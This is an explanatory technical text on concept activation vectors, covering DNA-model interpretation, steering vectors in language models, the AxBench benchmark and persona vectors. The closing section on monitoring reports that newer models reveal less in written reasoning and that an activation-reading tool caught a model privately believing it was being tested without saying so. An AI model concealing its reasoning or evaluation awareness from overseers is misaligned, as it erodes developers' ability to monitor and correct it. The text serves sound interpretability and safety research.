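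TPCAV's main practical advantage is that it works on networks without one-hot input. DNABERT-2, for example, reads DNA in tokens several letters long, which TF-MoDISco can't handle. Yang and Mahony trained DNABERT-2 further to predict binding of the protein FOXA1 in lung-cancer cells. The motifs for FOXA1 and JUND ranked among the top concepts and had a strong positive influence, which fits earlier evidence that FOXA1 depends on the group of proteins that includes JUND. Before this extra training, DNABERT-2 encoded known motifs more clearly than two other large DNA networks, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer, though it may not be the best of the three after training for a task.

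The maxATAC networks take the DNA sequence together with a measurement of how open the DNA is in a given cell. To separate the effects of these two inputs, the team paired real openness measurements with random DNA. In the network for RUNX1, a protein that regulates blood-cell genes, openness had a clear positive influence. Motifs rich in G and C had a negative influence, although their influence was generally positive in the networks that read only DNA. Yang and Mahony suggest that G and C serve as a proxy for openness when the network has no direct measurement of it. That would explain why the positive influence disappears, but not why it turns negative. The network may be using G and C as a suppressor variable, to correct the openness signal.

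BPNet has separate outputs for its four proteins, so one CAV can have a different influence on each. The motif for the SOX family of proteins raised the predicted binding of both Sox2 and Nanog. In maps that pass back only the part of the activation along a chosen CAV, the SOX motif contributed most for Nanog across the binding sites. The motif group that includes Nanog's own contributed little despite its positive influence, perhaps because few of the sites contain it.

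### Expected biology as the yardstick

The main evidence for TPCAV is that its results agree with known biology. Checking for this agreement is reasonable for CTCF, but it is a weak test of a method. A protein's own motif should always have a positive sign, so a procedure that gave every motif a positive sign would get a perfect score. TPCAV does give some negative signs for maxATAC, but nobody knows whether they are right. The concept examples are also unusual, since 36 copies of a ten-letter motif fill about a third of the input.

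The team could check the signs directly with sequences it already has. It could run each network on the random stretches of DNA with and without one inserted motif and see whether the motif raises the prediction.

Researchers widely rely on expected biology. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that explain a model's predictions. They found that 86 per cent used a single explanation method and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most reported one to three successes, and only 2.8 per cent tested an explanation in the laboratory.

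They then applied five methods to three large DNA networks and five transcription factors. Averaged over networks and transcription factors, the rank correlation between any two methods' maps was below 0.4. Even the closest pair shared fewer than half of their top 20 positions on the usual measure of overlap. Methods can disagree even when the network is highly accurate. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), three methods applied to a nearly perfect network disagreed even on whether the true motifs raised or lowered the prediction.

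Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the highest-scoring stretch of each map overlapped the known binding site, with 1 meaning a perfect overlap. On one of the networks, every method had a median above 0.5 for CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif. Medians for GATA1 and MAX were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP binds in regions rich in A and T. For both, the overlap was close to zero for most sequences with all five methods, which a paper showing only a few good examples would not have revealed.

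The maps may be faithful despite their near-zero scores. The network may recognise SP1 regions by their overall share of G and C, in which case a faithful map would not single out the motif. Deleting the top-ranked letters barely changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP, as one would expect if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence or if the maps had missed the important letters. An analyst can distinguish between these explanations by inserting the SP1 motif into random sequences while keeping the share of G and C fixed. If the prediction rises, the network uses the motif and the maps missed it.

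## Concept vectors in large language models

Building a CAV requires only activations and examples, so analysts can build one for a language model as easily as for a DNA model. Token-level saliency shows which words of a prompt affected an answer, but a concept such as flattery may not be expressed by any single word. Developers can also add a concept vector to the activations during generation to change the model's output, a technique called steering.

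### Building a direction from paired texts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use a popular recipe called contrastive activation addition. To build a vector for flattery, an analyst would collect questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which flatters the user. The analyst runs the model on each question twice, once with each letter filled in, and records one layer's activation at the letter. The vector is the average difference:

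v = average of [activation with the flattering answer − activation with the other answer]

Suppose a layer's activation is two numbers and the analyst has two questions. The activations are (3, 1) and (2, 2) with the flattering answers, and (1, 1) and (1, 0) with the others. The differences are (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the vector is their mean, (1.5, 1). This is the difference of means again, but the topic cancels because both texts in a pair contain the same question. The analyst also has to randomise which letter marks the flattering answer, or the vector will partly represent the letter "A".

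The token position matters because these models process text from left to right. In "the patient has no fever", the activation at "has" contains no information about the fever. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate validation questions and chose layer 13 for a Llama 2 model and layer 21 for a Qwen 1.5 model.

### Detecting, testing and steering

An analyst can use the vector v as a probe to detect the concept in a text. The dot product of v with the text's activation should be high if the text contains the concept. The analyst can also run TCAV as before, taking the gradient of a chosen logit along v. To steer the model, the analyst replaces the activation a with a + αv, where α sets the strength, and lets the model continue.

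The last two uses are related. If F is the output, the conceptual sensitivity is the slope of F(a + αv) at α = 0, so TCAV predicts the effect of a very small amount of steering. But none of the three results guarantees another. Suppose the first number in a layer is 4 for flattering texts and 0 for all others, while the second is always 1. The vector (1, 0) then detects flattery perfectly. The table shows what happens to a text without flattery under three possible versions of the rest of the network.

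| Output | Gradient along (1, 0) | Change after adding (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0 | 0 |
| relu(a₁ − 3) | 0 | +1 |
| a₁ − 2 relu(a₁ − 1) | +1 | −2 |

The first network encodes flattery, but its output doesn't depend on it. The second network's output changes with flattery, but the gradient test doesn't show this because the output is flat near zero. In the third, the gradient gives the wrong sign for the effect of a realistically sized step. A direction can also steer a network's output without detecting anything in the text. For example, adding (0, 1) raises the first network's output by 1, although the second number is the same in every text.

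Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the concept either. If the output were relu(a₁ − 5), it would be 0 for every ordinary text, because a₁ never exceeds 4. But adding (8, 0) to a text without flattery would raise the output to 3.

### TCAV on abusive-language classifiers

In an early study, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) applied the gradient test to text classifiers. They asked why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They suspected that the classifiers recognised explicit abuse, such as insults and swearing, but not implicit abuse, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

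They defined each concept with 100 tweets and made 1,000 CAVs for it, each the average activation of five of those tweets, chosen at random. They measured how sensitive the "abusive" logit was to each CAV on 2,000 random tweets. The table gives average TCAV scores for three classifiers based on RoBERTa. The last column gives the area under the curve on a test set of tweets about East Asia, in which most of the abuse was implicit.

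| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, two sets of examples | General hate | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00, 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00, 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tweets about East Asia | 0.90 | 0.87, 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The scores fit the explanation, since the classifier trained on pandemic-era tweets was the only one that responded to implicit abuse and the only one that did well on the test set.

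The zeros are harder to interpret. Nejadgholi and colleagues first trained linear classifiers, but the results changed so much with the choice of random texts that they could not be reproduced. They switched to plain averages of the concept tweets and did not subtract a comparison set, so each CAV also contains whatever all tweets have in common. If that common part contributed −2 to the sensitivity and implicit abuse contributed +1, the total would be −1 for every tweet and the score would be 0, even though the classifier responds to implicit abuse. Something like this probably happened, because CAVs made from unrelated tweets also scored 0.00 instead of the 0.5 that a meaningless direction should average.

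The researchers also used the scores to choose training data, which gives better evidence than the agreement in the table. They added one new tweet at a time to the explicit examples and measured how far the TCAV score fell. A large fall suggested that the tweet was implicit. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia classifier's training data raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.27 to 0.61 on the East Asia test set. Choosing tweets by the classifier's low confidence gave at most 0.54, and adding all 16,000 available tweets gave 0.58. The team picked the best number of tweets using the same test set, which inflates the results of both selection methods.

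*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) applies TCAV to similar classifiers and adds a score for the size of the positive sensitivities.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of detection and steering methods for models that generate text. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Another language model wrote the texts containing each concept, and each method had 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

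To evaluate steering, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the reply followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept using half of the instructions, then measured the final score on the other half.

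| Method | Detection, area under curve | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its training doesn't specify which concepts to find. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model. LoRA adjusts the model by training a small set of extra weights.

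The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder's direction by how well it detected the labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made its steering slightly worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model much better than any vector did, so a prompt is the better first choice for developers who only want to change what a model writes.

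The detection results look less impressive given that a classifier based on word counts, without the model's activations, scored 0.914. A vector could also do well by detecting vocabulary, much as the false-positive CAVs for images detected backgrounds. The concepts came from automatic labels for the autoencoders' directions, and these labels tend to describe particular words, so the benchmark provides less evidence about abstract traits such as honesty.

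Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that autoencoders come close to LoRA on this benchmark if supervised training guides the choice and labelling of their directions. That performance would still be well below prompting's in the original results.

Even single neurons can steer a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples, using what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered the model about as well as trained methods.

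### Why the best detector is a poor steering vector

As described earlier, a linear classifier's correction for noise can turn its direction away from the change that the concept itself makes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between the two extremes:

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × difference of means

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group of texts, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a classifier that corrects fully for noise, and a very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means. In the earlier example, the difference of means is (2, 1) and the variances are 4 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the classifier's direction, (0.5, 1), and λ = 2 gives (0.33, 0.33), which points between the classifier's direction and the difference of means.

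Steering harder usually changes more than the intended concept, so to compare directions fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested vectors for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. The difference of means was not always the best for steering. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts to build and test the vectors.

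In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the difference of means also fails. They asked a small Gemma model about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear classifier perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things. The difference of means also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers, not fewer.

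The team then built a direction from the output weights, pointing towards cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things. This direction and the difference of means both detected non-existent things almost perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between them was only 0.11. Many different directions can detect the same concept, and high detection accuracy does not indicate which ones will steer the model.

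The results were different for output format. The model always wrapped data in formatting marks. One direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect. Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction predicts such successes, so developers have to add the vector and look at the output.

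### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of each vector on individual questions from 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions or personality. For each question, they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the seven results. For example, if the logit difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the slope is 1.5.

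In every dataset, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, which showed up as negative slopes. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. The share of questions with a positive slope is a finite-step version of the TCAV score, so the vectors would score only slightly above 0.5 on those datasets.

Much of the variation in some datasets came from the question format. A vector might work better when the answer showing the behaviour was B or "Yes", even though the team had balanced the letters and words in the training examples. The letter that worked better differed between datasets, so no single correction would fix all of them.

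Vectors that worked well with the original prompts generally kept working when the team added instructions for or against the behaviour. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model. However, vectors tended to transfer less well when the added instructions changed the model's behaviour more. This is a problem because developers usually want to steer a model towards something it would not do by itself. The study used two models that are now old and tested them only on multiple-choice questions.

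Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit with free-form answers. They steered three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions the models had answered wrongly. When a model's wrong answers had varied between repeated attempts, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. When the model had given the same wrong answer at least four times out of five, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even when the model had given it in another attempt.

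Researchers have begun to look for warning signs that can be checked without steering every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors are more reliable when the individual differences averaged to produce them point in similar directions. In the flattery example, the differences (2, 0) and (1, 2) have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean, (1.5, 1). The differences (5, 0) and (−2, 2) have the same mean, but their average similarity to it is only 0.32, so an analyst should trust that vector less. Reliability was also higher when the two groups of activations were further apart. Good separation is therefore a useful sign, but the example of the invented place names shows that it doesn't guarantee reliability.

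*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures into four types. In the most common type, which accounts for 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation lies on the opposite side from the concept. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27 per cent of failures, the layer is so sensitive to small disturbances that steering has almost no consistent effect, and the paper suggests trying a neighbouring layer.

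### Persona vectors and monitoring

Researchers at Anthropic applied the difference of means to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure then produces activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their averages. Subtracting the vector while the model generates text can suppress a trait that further training accidentally introduced. Researchers later made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each end of the scale, and combined them to control several traits at once.

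Developers can also use a persona vector to monitor a model. Suppose the average dot product between the model's activations and a flattery vector rises from 0.3 to 1.1 after a round of training. The developer then has a reason to read the model's replies, but can't conclude from the increase alone that the model has become more flattering. It could have become better at recognising flattery in what users write. The *AxBench* results suggest that a difference of means works better for this kind of detection than for steering, although few of the benchmark's concepts resembled character traits.

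Monitoring of this kind has become more important because the newest models reveal less in their written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason he gave was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

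Some of the monitors Anthropic now runs in production are based on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

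A written description can mention a concept nobody thought to look for, whereas a CAV can only measure one already defined with examples. But training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that his team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A CAV at least gives one number for one stated concept, and a developer can measure its error rate on labelled texts. If a written description mentions an unexpected concept, the developer can collect examples of it, build a vector and test whether steering along that vector changes the model's behaviour.
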